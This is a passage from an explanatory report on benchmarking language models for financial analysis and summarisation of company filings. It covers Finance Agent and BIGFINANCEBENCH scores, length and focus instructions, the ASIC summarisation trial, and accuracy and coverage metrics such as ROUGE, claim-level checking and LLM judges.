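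| Adjustments | Reconcile official profit with the company's own measure | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Compare the valuations of similar companies | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Compare the prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Build a valuation or takeover model | 34.5% |

Models did better at following one company over time than at comparing several, as in *Fin-RATE*, although the comparisons here also require difficult accounting adjustments. They scored lowest on financial modelling, partly because its steps depend on one another. A model that gets each of ten linked steps right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. In one valuation task, GPT 5.4 Nano took 34 turns to produce an answer similar in form to the one Claude Opus 4.7 produced in 12. Nano's figures were close to the required ones but outside the tolerance, and it scored zero on most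 checks.

Vals AI gives two figures for the best all-pass score, 50.88% and 55.79%. The higher one is probably current, because it appears beside the October leader's 65.40%. The lower one was probably the record before Gemini 4 Argon, set by the runner-up, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It is about ten points below that model's main score, a gap similar to the leader's. By either figure, the best model gave a complete answer only about half the time.

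An answer can pass every check even when the opposite answer is also defensible. One sample question asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay a rebate to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US law requires a rebate when an insurer spends too small a share of its premiums on medical care. The sample answer was no, based on the company's overall figures, and it passed every check. It also noted that Centene owed $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025 under the same rule, because the law applies to individual plans. An answer of "yes" that cited those debts would be defensible, but it would very likely have failed.

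Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable. On the original version, OpenAI's o3 got 48.3%, according to The Decoder. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.4%, but it got 51.5% on v2. V2 has harder questions, tighter tolerances and the dealbreaker rule, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

Vals AI has now replaced v2 with v2.1. The new scores feed into Vals AI's *Vals Index*, which averages v2.1 with a test of building financial models in Excel to get a finance score. Taking the component scores in the order of the index's formula, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest v2.1 score among the fifteen top models on 25 November 2026, with 69.5%. Gemini 4 Neon followed with 68.6%. Seven of the fifteen also have a score on v2:

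| Model | v2, October | v2.1, November | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | 67.7% | +2.3 |
| Wonder Full | 59.1% | 67.6% | +8.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.6% | 67.8% | +9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58.1% | 67.3% | +9.2 |
| Wonder | 56.6% | 65.5% | +8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.5% | 60.4% | +6.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52.0% | 61.8% | +9.8 |

Gemini 4 Argon led Claude Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on v2 in October, but the two are level on v2.1. The models presumably stayed the same, so the lead reflected something particular to v2's questions or marking and gave firms little reason to choose one model over the other.

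### Marking the working separately

Readers of a financial answer often need to check how the model reached it, so *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores. One is the share of final answers that are right. The other, the rubric score, is the share of points earned for the whole derivation, including the calculation and the choice of source, period and definition. The judges see the model's answer and a record of its searches, tool results and calculations.

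The 928 tasks have 15,656 checks worth 36,241 points in total. As a rule of thumb, question writers were to include a step in the rubric only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would expect it in any perfect answer, whichever valid method it used. Nobody measured whether the checks meet that standard, and an outside audit found errors in some of the public questions, as described earlier.

One task asks how fast recurring revenue would grow at Udemy, an online learning company, under stated assumptions. The model must start from $527.20 million, apply a customer retention rate of 97% to get $511.38 million, and add $25 million from new customers. The result is $536.38 million, or growth of 1.74%. The final figure is worth 10 points, about a third of the total points.

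Even with this partial credit, a model that used the wrong retention rate but did everything else properly would lose at least three-quarters of the points, because it would lose those for the rate and for each figure calculated from it. To reward a sound method after one bad input, markers need to recalculate the later steps from the model's own figure.

| Model | Rubric score | Final answers right |
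|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% |

The scores are low partly because question writers kept a question only if at least two leading systems had failed it, including the research agent from Rogo, the company behind the test. All ten models in the test did better on the rubric than on final answers, by 16 points on average. The two scores give the same order for 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models.

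The two Gemini models are an exception. Gemini 3.1 Pro got more final answers right than Gemini 3 Flash but earned fewer points for its working. The judges can reward only the steps they see, so Pro may have lost points for steps it worked out but didn't show. That penalty would be fair if the model were used by a bank that has to document its analysis.

Wang and colleagues also used the rubric to examine where derivations go wrong. In runs where a model had passed every check on finding and defining the inputs, nine of the ten models earned between 84% and 88% of the calculation points. Most of the difference between strong and weak models therefore arose earlier, when they chose the source, period or definition. This may be changing as agents get better at searching, since the newer models in the FinFIRST tests had more trouble with the final calculation and assembly. The five best models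 scored 6 to 9 points lower on questions that needed an 8-K than on those that needed a 10-K, perhaps because 8-Ks have a less standard layout.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, marked every run. They agreed almost perfectly on whether final answers were right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.95 for every model. They agreed less about the working. Claude gave GPT-5.5 a rubric score 5.3 points higher than Gemini did, enough to rank it first under Claude and third under Gemini. Averaging the two judges' scores makes the published ranking steadier, but the top three models are only 0.3 points apart, so their order on the rubric means very little.

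## Setting length limits and focus instructions for summaries

"Summarise Harrow's 10-Q" is a poor test instruction because almost any accurate paragraph would satisfy it. One model might write 40 words about the licence settlement and another 400 about the tools market, and a marker would have no agreed reason to prefer either. The tester has to make the instruction specific enough that even an accurate summary can fail.

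For a lender, the instruction might read:

"Summarise Harrow Tools' third-quarter 10-Q for a loan officer who is deciding whether to renew the company's credit line. Report only on profitability. Write 50 words, give or take 10%, and give the page number for each figure. If the filing contains nothing on the subject, reply 'Nothing on profitability'."

| Part of the instruction | In the Harrow task | Check |
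|---|---|---|
| Reader and purpose | A loan officer renewing a credit line | None directly, but they decide which facts go on the list of required points |
| Length limit | 45 to 55 words | A program counts the words |
| Focus instruction | Profitability only | A person or LLM judge marks each sentence as on or off the subject |
| Page references | One for each reported figure | A program looks for the figure on that page |
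| Reply if the source is silent | "Nothing on profitability" | The tester runs the same instruction on a document that doesn't mention the subject |

The page check also requires choosing between printed page numbers and positions in the PDF, because the two often differ. As with single figures, the check can't show whether a number came from the right column.

### Counting the words

A model might reply to the Harrow instruction like this:

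"Operating margin was 15.0%, unchanged from the previous year (p. 4). Revenue included a one-off $20 million licence settlement with no associated cost (p. 11). Without it, the margin would have been 10.7%, and operating income would have fallen from $57 million the previous year to $42 million."

Whether this is long enough depends on how the program counts. The usual measure is the relative length error:

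relative length error = (actual length − target length) / target length

| Counting method | Words | Error against 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces | 45 | −10% |
| Split at spaces, leaving out page references | 41 | −18% |
| Split at spaces and punctuation, so "15.0%" is two words | 48 | −4% |

With a tolerance of 10%, the summary passes under two of the counting methods and fails under the third. Financial text is full of decimals, hyphens and references, so the tester should choose the counting rule in advance and tell the model whether page references count toward the limit.

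Averaging these errors over many summaries can hide them, because a 60-word summary and a 40-word one average 50 words. *LARFT* (2026), which presents a method of training models to follow length instructions, reports two measures that avoid this: the average size of the deviation and the share of replies within an acceptable distance of the target. It also uses a test of longer writing that penalises a text more heavily for being too short than for being too long. A bank whose summaries have to fit a box on a form would want the heavier penalty to fall on summaries that are too long.

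A ten-word summary satisfies the instruction "no more than 50 words" but not "50 words", so a maximum usually needs a minimum as well.

### How much fits

The compression ratio shows how much a summary has to leave out:

compression ratio = source length / summary length

Summarising a 5,000-word MD&A in 100 words compresses it 50 to 1. If each fact takes about 15 words, the summary has room for six, with ten words left to connect them. The answer key has to fit that limit. If it lists twelve required points of that size, even a perfect summary will cover only half of them.

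Papers define the ratio in different ways. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) divides source length by summary length, as above. *HeSum* (2024), a set of Hebrew articles and summaries, subtracts the summary's share of the source from 1, so 50 to 1 would become 0.98. *BOE-XSUM* (2025), a set of Spanish legal notices, divides summary length by source length, then mistakenly adds a percent sign. Its table gives 0.0050%, but its notices average 3,668 words and its summaries 17, which is about 0.5%.

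Most well-known summarisation tests require far less compression than a filing does. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) used seven of them, with compression ratios from 4.8:1 for chat conversations to 18.5:1 for very short news summaries. Cutting an average MD&A, about 17,000 words, to 100 words gives a ratio of 170:1. A good score on news articles is therefore weak evidence that a model can choose what to keep from a 10-K.

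The ratio doesn't fully describe the difficulty, though. The Spanish notices have a ratio of about 216 to 1, but a 17-word summary has room for only one fact, such as that Spain's aviation safety agency is paying Oracle about €1.2 million for maintenance and support. A 200-word summary of a 43,000-word document would have the same ratio, but the model would have to choose about thirteen facts from hundreds. Repetition in the text also makes the task easier, and scattered important facts make it harder.

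### ReguSum

*An empirical study of long document summarisation methods* (2026) tests summarisation of American regulatory documents at compression ratios of more than 200 to 1. Its dataset, ReguSum, pairs documents from the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, with abstracts written by the agencies. The documents date from 2020 to 2024.

The study compares three ways of handling long documents. The first works with the document's structure, by cutting it off at a certain point, dividing it into chunks, or summarising each section and then summarising the summaries (hierarchical summarisation). The second uses seven variants of retrieval to pick passages. The third groups passages with similar meanings before summarising them.

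None of the retrieval variants beat the strongest methods based on the document's structure. Grouping passages by meaning worked best when combined with hierarchical summarisation. Retrieval probably did poorly because a request for a general summary, such as "the most important points", gives the search nothing specific to look for, unlike a question about Harrow's margin, which contains the word "margin".

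ReguSum scores summaries against the agency's abstract, so a summary that included different but equally important facts would score lower. Its documents come from the agencies themselves and probably contain fewer tables of figures than company filings do. For a bank, the result is mainly a reason to try hierarchical summarisation before paying for a search system.

### Comparing summaries of equal length

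A longer summary has room for more of the source's important facts, so it tends to score higher on coverage, the share of those facts that it contains. Suppose the answer key for a filing lists ten points, and one model covers six of them in 100 words while another covers eight in 150. The second model scores higher on coverage, but if each point takes 15 words, it missed two points that it had room for, while the first covered as many as would fit. The longer summary also contains more statements that could be wrong.

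Giving every model the same limit removes most of this problem. If a summary falls outside the tolerance, the tester can return it once with its word count and ask for a revision, then report separately how many summaries were the right length at the first attempt. Overlong summaries should stay in the comparison. Many of them probably come from the most complicated filings, so if they were excluded, a model that often ran over would not be marked on the hardest documents.

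Another option is to mark only the first 100 words. This is simple, but it penalises a model that puts its conclusion last.

Having the model summarise the same filing at two lengths, such as 50 and 200 words, also helps show what it drops. If the Harrow settlement appears only in the longer summary, the model found the note but gave it too little priority. If the settlement appears in neither, the model may have missed the note.

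### Why models miss word counts

A language model writes one token at a time without a built-in word counter, and tokens don't correspond neatly to words. It also learned to write mostly from texts that don't state their own length. A reasoning model can partly overcome this by drafting a summary, counting the words and revising before it replies. An agent can run a program that counts them exactly.

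*LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models on length targets of up to 32,000 words. Most followed short targets reasonably well but became much less accurate beyond a certain length, and almost all fell short of the maximum output that their makers advertised. A large context window didn't help. Reasoning models did best, outperforming even models designed to write long texts.

These results are from 2025 and newer models may do better, but they suggest that length is a manageable problem for summaries of 50 to 300 words. Length matters more for a bank that wants a 5,000-word briefing. When *LARFT* used the same test in 2026, it left out targets of 4,000 words or more because the models it was training couldn't write that much.

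Limits on bullets or sentences are probably the easiest for a model to follow, because there are only a few to count and each has a visible beginning. Word limits are harder, and character limits are harder still because the model doesn't process text letter by letter. *LIFEBench* sets its targets in words, so it doesn't test this ranking. Limiting only the number of bullets does little to control length, since a model can put 60 words in each. One prompt in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) requires exactly 20 bullets and about 240 to 250 words in total.

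A limit in tokens is awkward for people to check because different models split the same text into different tokens. Software can enforce the limit by stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens, but the summary may then end mid-sentence. In the Harrow reply above, this could cut off the 10.7% margin, which is in the last sentence.

### How focus instructions fail

Suppose a tester asks a model to summarise Harrow's dividend policy, which the extract doesn't mention. The model might write "Harrow's steady margin supports its ability to return cash to shareholders" instead of replying that the extract has nothing on the subject. This is filler that uses the vocabulary of the subject without reporting anything about it. A worse reply would be "Harrow maintained its quarterly dividend", because the claim is invented and a reader can't tell without opening the filing.

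When the source does cover the subject, the usual failure is missing some mentions of it. For example, a summary of Harrow's profitability based only on the table stays on subject but leaves out the settlement.

Each failure needs its own measure. The share of the summary's sentences that are on the subject will reveal filler, but a summary consisting of one relevant sentence scores 100%, so the tester also needs to measure the share of relevant mentions in the source that the summary includes. To test for invention, some of the documents must not mention the subject at all.

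If the focus is a named company or person, a text search can find most mentions. Someone should still read the document for indirect references, such as "the lender" or "our largest customer".

### The ASIC trial

In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, tested a focus instruction on submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Amazon Web Services ran the five-week trial. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, Meta's Llama2-70B and ten ASIC staff had to summarise five submissions with a focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, and to include page references and context.

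Reviewers who didn't know AI was involved gave the staff 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the model 35 (47%), according to the trial report that Johnson (2024) quotes in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI because they understand the task*. The reviewers used five criteria, each worth 15 points. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* gives the scores for three of them, and the remaining points in each total are the combined score for the other two.

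| Criterion | Llama2-70B | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 10 | 12 |
| Mentions of ASIC | 5 | 15 |
| Recommendations on conflicts of interest | 5 | 8 |
| Length and references to more regulation, combined | 15 | 26 |
| Total | 35 | 61 |

Mentions of ASIC account for 10 of the 26 points between the totals, while coherence accounts for two. The model's summaries read almost as well as the staff's but left out much of what the instruction asked for. The staff had an advantage because they worked at ASIC and would recognise an indirect reference to it. Even the staff got only about half marks for recommendations, so that part of the task may have been unclear.

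interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at* quotes the reviewers at length, and their comments describe all three failures. One reviewer called the references to ASIC "wordy and pointless". Another noted that the model had missed commentary under the heading "corporate regulator", which refers to ASIC. A third complained of analysis that didn't come from the document, whereas the human summary "just said no references to ASIC". The model also took recommendations from an attachment and presented them as the submission's own. Reviewers generally thought such summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check them.

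ASIC's chair told a Senate committee that the output was bland but not misleading. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) points out that the draft trial report found some of it was misleading.

### What the outputs looked like

ASIC later released sample outputs in response to a freedom of information request. They include outputs from three models, labelled A, B and C. Some seem to date from when ASIC was still choosing a model, so they aren't necessarily the summaries that the reviewers marked.

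One output's section on ASIC in The Australia Institute's submission states that the regulator is "not explicitly mentioned", but that the submission's emphasis on ethics "aligns with ASIC's role". Another output reports that the submission mentions ASIC once and gives no further information about it, then continues for three more paragraphs, partly about the legal structure of partnerships.

The models also disagreed about basic facts. For a submission from Boston Consulting Group, Model A reported mentions of ASIC on two pages, while B and C reported none. For one by Allan Fels, a former competition regulator, Model A listed a mention on every page from 5 to 17, whereas Model C listed only pages 5 and 6. Fels's submission is about separating audit from consulting, but Model B's four-sentence summary was about wages and inflation. The file probably included unrelated attached material. Model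 B's overall summary of two other submissions was just "None".

Page references were no more reliable. For one submission, one output placed the mentions of ASIC on pages 11, 12, 15 and 19, and another placed them all on page 28. This was submission number 28, so the model may have mistaken that for a page number. A program that searched the cited pages for "ASIC" would have exposed such errors in seconds.

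Some of the trouble may have come from how the model received the documents. Llama 2 could take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, and many of the outputs refer to "additional context" and a "refined answer". This suggests the software supplied a submission in pieces and asked the model to revise its answer after each one. Some of the resulting text switches between yes and no on whether the submission mentions ASIC.

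The trial was small, with one model and five marked submissions. FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reports that ASIC loaded around 50 submissions, so it may have used the rest for development. The team spent only one week improving the model and its prompts, and found that specific instructions worked better than generic ones. Three of the five reviewers said afterwards they had suspected AI was involved, so the marking wasn't completely blind.

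### Focused summaries by later models

Newer models can read a whole submission at once, which removes one cause of the contradictions. The news site interest.co.nz asked Llama 3.1, a successor to the Llama 2 model used in the trial, to summarise its article about the trial. The summary was mostly right but wrongly described Llama 2 as Amazon's model.

*Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a focused summary can keep the important information. Claude summarised each document for a particular question, without seeing the correct answer, and Qwen3.5-Flash then answered the question. The documents averaged 15,190 tokens and the summaries 460, a ratio of 33 to 1.

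| What Qwen received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The document | 72.6% |
| Claude's summary | 93.0% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The summary can't have left out much that was needed to answer the question. But a summary written for a known question may contain the answer, so some of the gain probably comes from Claude's ability to answer the question. The test also doesn't show how well the summary would serve a reader with a different question.

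Small models that a firm can run itself appear weaker, although the usual scores are hard to interpret. *ReSUM* (2026) tested four models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on QMSum, a set of meeting transcripts with queries that each summary has to answer. Without extra training, the models scored between 0.17 and 0.27 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The *ReSUM* system, which has several models work together, scored higher. ROUGE-1 counts matching words regardless of meaning, so it can't show whether a summary followed its focus instruction. For example, "Harrow's margin held steady only because of the settlement" and "Harrow's margin held steady, and not because of the settlement" would get almost the same score.

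## Marking a summary for accuracy and coverage

A summary of Harrow's quarter can have the right length and subject but still contain a wrong figure or leave out the settlement. It therefore needs two scores, one for accuracy and one for coverage. The oldest automatic method counts the words a summary shares with one that a person wrote, which measures neither properly.

### Why counting shared words fails

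ROUGE-1, described earlier, belongs to the best-known family of word-overlap scores. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose that the reference summary for Harrow is: "Revenue rose 8.4% to $412 million and operating margin held at 15.0%, but only because of a one-off licence settlement." One model copies it but changes $412 million to $472 million. A second model stops after "15.0%". A third writes: "Sales grew 8.4%. Profitability looked steady at 15.0%, thanks to a single licensing payment." Splitting words at spaces and balancing precision against recall gives these scores:

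| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with the wrong revenue | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Copy without the settlement | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The summary with the wrong digit scores higher than the paraphrase, which is the reverse of what a lender would want. This happens because a wrong digit loses no more marks than any other changed word, while the paraphrase loses marks for nearly every word it replaces.

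*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic scores with human marks on seven sets of summaries. It used a correlation that is 1 when a score gives the same order as people do and 0 when the two are unrelated. On US government reports, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, had a correlation of 0.55 with human marks for coverage and −0.06 with those for accuracy. Word overlap can therefore give a rough idea of whether a summary covers the right material, but is close to useless for finding errors.

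ROUGE scores also depend on the type of document. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of similar quality scored about twice as high on ROUGE-L for government reports as for earnings calls.

### Marking one claim at a time

The usual alternative is to split the summary into single claims and look for support for each one in the source. Separately, the marker lists the source's important facts and checks which of them the summary contains. This gives two scores:

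faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the summary

coverage = important facts in the summary / all important facts on the list

Suppose that a model writes: "Revenue rose 8.4%, reaching $412 million. Operating margin held at 15.0%, and management raised its guidance." This contains four claims:

| Claim | Evidence in the extract | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 8.4% | 380 to 412 | Yes |
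| Revenue reached $412 million | 412, in millions | Yes |
| Operating margin held at 15.0% | 62 / 412 and 57 / 380 | Yes |
| Management raised its guidance | The company left it unchanged | No |

The tester's list has five important facts:

| Important fact | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| Revenue grew 8.4% | Yes |
| Operating margin was steady at 15.0% | Yes |
| Revenue included a one-off settlement of $20 million | No |
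| Without the settlement, revenue grew 3.2% | No |
| Guidance was unchanged | No, the summary contradicts it |

Faithfulness is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and coverage is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Correcting the claim about guidance would raise faithfulness to 100% and coverage to 60%, but the summary would still leave out the settlement.

The score also depends on how the marker splits sentences into claims. If "Revenue rose 8.4%, reaching $412 million" counts as one claim, the same summary's faithfulness falls to 2 out of 3, or 67%. Markers therefore need to use the same splitting rule for every model in a comparison.

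*SAUCE* (2026) automates this method for recorded conversations. It checks each claim against passages of the original transcript, which worked significantly better than checking against a list of extracted facts. This may be because a list can leave out true facts. In the Harrow example, the claim that revenue reached $412 million is true, but it isn't on the list of important facts.

For coverage, *SAUCE* asks a language model for only the most important facts, with the number set by the length of the source and the amount of compression. When asked for every fact, the model often produced more than 100 from a ten-minute recording. Because the list varies from run to run, *SAUCE* generates it five times and joins the lists. If the duplicates stay in, a fact that appears in all five lists counts five times as much as one that appears once.

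Which facts are important also depends on the kind of document. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) drew up separate categories of important facts for six kinds of text. The categories for government reports include recommendations, regulation and financial information. Two specialists preferred the resulting lists to general-purpose ones in 75% of comparisons.

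Human markers then checked summaries of 150 documents. In English, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 86% and 89% for faithfulness but only 50% to 55% for coverage. A summary has to leave things out, so some of the omissions were probably sensible. But these models had the most room to improve on coverage, which a test of faithfulness alone would not have measured.

### Main facts and supporting details

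Simple coverage gives every fact on the list the same weight. Fahimi and colleagues instead label each fact as main or supporting and combine the two groups in a preservation score:

preservation score = share of main facts kept × (1 − share of supporting facts kept)

Suppose a lender treats Harrow's revenue growth, the settlement, and revenue growth excluding the settlement as main facts, and the steady margin and unchanged guidance as supporting facts. The summary above keeps one of the three main facts and one of the two supporting facts, so it scores 1/3 × (1 − 1/2), or 0.17. If the model corrects its claim about guidance, the summary keeps both supporting facts and its score falls to zero.

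The formula suits short news digests, where details crowd out the main point. Fahimi and colleagues themselves advise against relying on it alone for regulatory filings and audit reports, where readers may want the details. Reporting the two shares separately would be simpler for a bank.

### Claude 2 and GPT-4 on 1,000 annual reports

In their study of 2023 models, Cao and colleagues traced the contents of each summary back to the source MD&A. Between 31% and 42% of the summary sentences by Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 were nearly word-for-word copies of a sentence in the filing. Another 9% to 15% combined two sentences from it. Copying keeps the wording accurate, but a copied sentence can still mislead if the summary leaves out a qualification in the sentence that followed it.

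In the shuffling experiment described earlier, GPT-4 still favoured the opening paragraphs but Claude 2 did not. Many of the sentences that Claude chose from the shuffled text came from the beginning of the original MD&A, which suggests that Claude identified the overview as important wherever it appeared.

More recent work has found that models draw more on the beginning and end of a document than on the middle. *ARC* (2025) reports this pattern in summaries of long legal texts, where it reduced coverage of important arguments in the middle. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that every untrained model it tested drew too little evidence from the middle, while most of the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document. Training on shuffled documents could reduce this imbalance, but it also made the citations worse.

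The use of numbers varied even more. Claude 2.1 included an average of 11.6 figures in 230 words, and GPT-4 included 5.8 in 422 words. GPT-3.5 gave no figures in 831 of its 1,000 summaries. Most figures in the filings appeared only in tables, but these made up just 8% of the figures in Claude 2.1's summaries and 5% of those in GPT-4's. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for figures, including those in tables, its average rose to 18.9.

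Claude 2.1's summaries also contained an average of 2.8 figures that weren't in the filing. Most such figures were derived from numbers in the filing rather than made up. For Claude 2.0, 86% came from simple operations such as rounding or subtraction.

### Four kinds of numeric error

The lead author checked the figures in summaries of 20 filings to find the real errors, then sorted them into four types. The percentages below are shares of all the figures checked, and the examples use Harrow to illustrate each type.

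| Type | Harrow example | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | "Net debt fell to $85 million" (the extract has no debt figure) | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Arithmetic error | "Revenue grew by $42 million" (it grew by 32) | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | "Revenue grew 9%" (it grew 8.4%) | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | "Quarterly revenue was $1,196 million" (nine months) | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |

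Context mismatch was the most common type of error for all three models. It is the equivalent, in summaries, of the wrong-column errors described earlier for single-figure answers.

The overall error rates were 6.48% for Claude 2.0, 3.97% for Claude 2.1 and 5.74% for GPT-4, but they are rough. The rates for the four error types don't add up to the published total for Claude 2.0 or GPT-4. GPT-4 used so few figures that its rate represents only about seven errors. One published example of a context mismatch looks correct, because the summary gives a share of 89% for 2018 and the filing gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017.

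### Newer results on financial summaries

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) found that Mistral-7B, a small model, made more numeric errors after extra financial training, though a bank might expect fewer. They tested it on 240 texts, 80 of them extracts from real 10-Ks and the rest synthetic, and counted the summaries that contained an invented amount of money.

| Version of the model | Summaries with an invented amount |
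|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% |
| Trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing | 82.5% |
| Trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing | 64.6% |
| Trained on 3,500 examples of writing, questions and calculations | 90.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version, but its findings and table give 90.8%. The third version's lower rate is partly misleading because that version sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented content.

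The trained models seem to have learned that a financial summary should contain certain figures. "USD 3.3 billion" and a few other amounts kept appearing in summaries of unrelated texts. The problem was worst when the source contained no absolute amounts. The trained models then invented one in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the original model. A tester can check a finance model for this problem by asking it to summarise a few passages without amounts.

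A program can easily spot an invented dollar amount, but Li and Liu also describe inventions that are harder to detect. "Growth of 11%" has no currency sign, and "maintained stable debt levels" has no number, so checking the second means understanding the claim. Their finding comes from one small model from several years ago, so it can't show how often current systems do this, but it is a good reason to test a specialised model against the original it was built from.

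Another possible check is to ask for the same summary several times and look for disagreements. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested this at the bank BNY on synthetic financial texts with easily confused names. They generated ten responses to each request with models including GPT-5.4. In 99% of the cases with an error, software that groups responses by meaning put all ten in the same group, so a bank that took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have missed nearly all the errors.

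This doesn't necessarily mean the model made the same mistake ten times, because the software grouped responses by overall similarity and could easily count two summaries that differ in one figure as the same. A finer measure of similarity worked better on GPT-5.4's summaries, giving a faulty summary a higher risk score than a sound one about 75% of the time. The rate was only 47% for summaries by the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, slightly worse than chance. None of these studies gives an error rate for a current leading model summarising real filings.

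### Asking a judge for one overall score

Many testers ask an LLM judge to rate the whole summary instead of checking each claim separately. *FinDebate* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark 15 reports on earnings calls from 1 to 4 for qualities including factual accuracy and coverage of key points. With the full FinDebate system, five models averaged between 3.39 and 3.64. Such scores are quick to produce, but they don't show which fact is wrong or missing.

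Judges' scores can also bunch together at the top of the scale. When Fahimi and colleagues asked a judge to rate how free eight models' contract summaries were of invented content, every model's average rounded to 1.00. Checking the same summaries fact by fact gave coverage between 6% and 20%. The wider range makes the models easier to tell apart, although the researchers haven't yet tested whether people prefer the higher-scoring summaries.

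A strict length limit caused the opposite problem. The researchers asked five models to summarise related documents together in 100 words. On a set that included earnings calls, the judge's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on freedom from invention fell from 10.00 to 3.63 out of 10. The judge had compared each short summary with a reference of about 450 to 600 words. When the researchers read 30 low-scoring summaries, they found that the judge had often treated missing details as inventions.

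Fact-by-fact marking gave a very different ranking. Across the two sets with the 100-word limit, Claude had the highest faithfulness, at 98.6%. An internal model from ServiceNow, the researchers' employer, had the lowest, at 72.6%, but the judge gave it the best overall scores. It also broke the length limit most often. ROUGE-L and the judge ranked different models first in all four comparisons, so a bank could have bought a different model depending on the marking method it used.

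### Judges on long government reports

Nguyen and colleagues tested how closely LLM judges' scores for whole summaries followed human marks. They used three fairly small models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, both separately and as a panel. The table gives the highest correlation that any judge or panel achieved:

| Source | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Patents | 1.00 | 0.95 |
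| Scientific papers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Government reports | 0.66 | 0.02 |

On government reports, the judges were moderately good at marking accuracy, but their coverage scores barely correlated with the human ones. This is plausible, because a judge can check a claim against one passage but has to compare the summary with the whole document to find what is missing. SummaC, an older program that checks whether the source supports the summary's sentences, reached 0.58 for coverage.

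However, the result may overstate the judges' weakness, because the human markers' scores and the judges' scores measured different things. The human markers decided whether each sentence in the summary was relevant, and the researchers used the average as the coverage score, so a summary consisting of one relevant sentence would get full marks. The judges had to rate how well the summary covered the document's important information. The comparison also involved only 12 summarising systems and 17 documents.

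The same paper has some evidence that smaller judgements help. One judge, Llama 3.1, also marked the government reports by a second method, apparently sentence by sentence. Its correlation with human marks rose from −0.11 to 0.36 for coverage and from 0.22 to 0.55 for accuracy. With so few systems, the coverage result could still be due to chance, and the second method had no correlation with human marks on scientific papers.

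Fact-by-fact marking did better in the tests by Min and colleagues. Across six kinds of English text, the coverage scores from four larger judges correlated with human scores at 0.65 to 0.74, and their faithfulness scores at 0.55 to 0.67. These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the human markers saw a language model's suggested labels as they worked.

### Where judges agree with people

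Model judges have done very well on some other tasks. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) had GPT-4o answer three yes-or-no questions on 522 support cases about whether the notes covered the customer's problem, recorded what the support agent had promised, and were true to the conversation. GPT-4o matched an expert's answers better than the ordinary human markers did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times as fast. The checks were narrow, though, and someone had already decided which facts mattered.

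*CourtPressGER* (2025) compared a language model judge's scores for summaries of German court decisions with human rankings of ten set-ups. The two orders were almost the same (correlation of magnitude 0.94). But ranking set-ups by their average scores is much easier than marking one summary, because mistakes on individual summaries can cancel out. In *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of summaries of scientific papers agreed moderately well with human ratings (kappa 0.58 to 0.64), though on only 15 samples.

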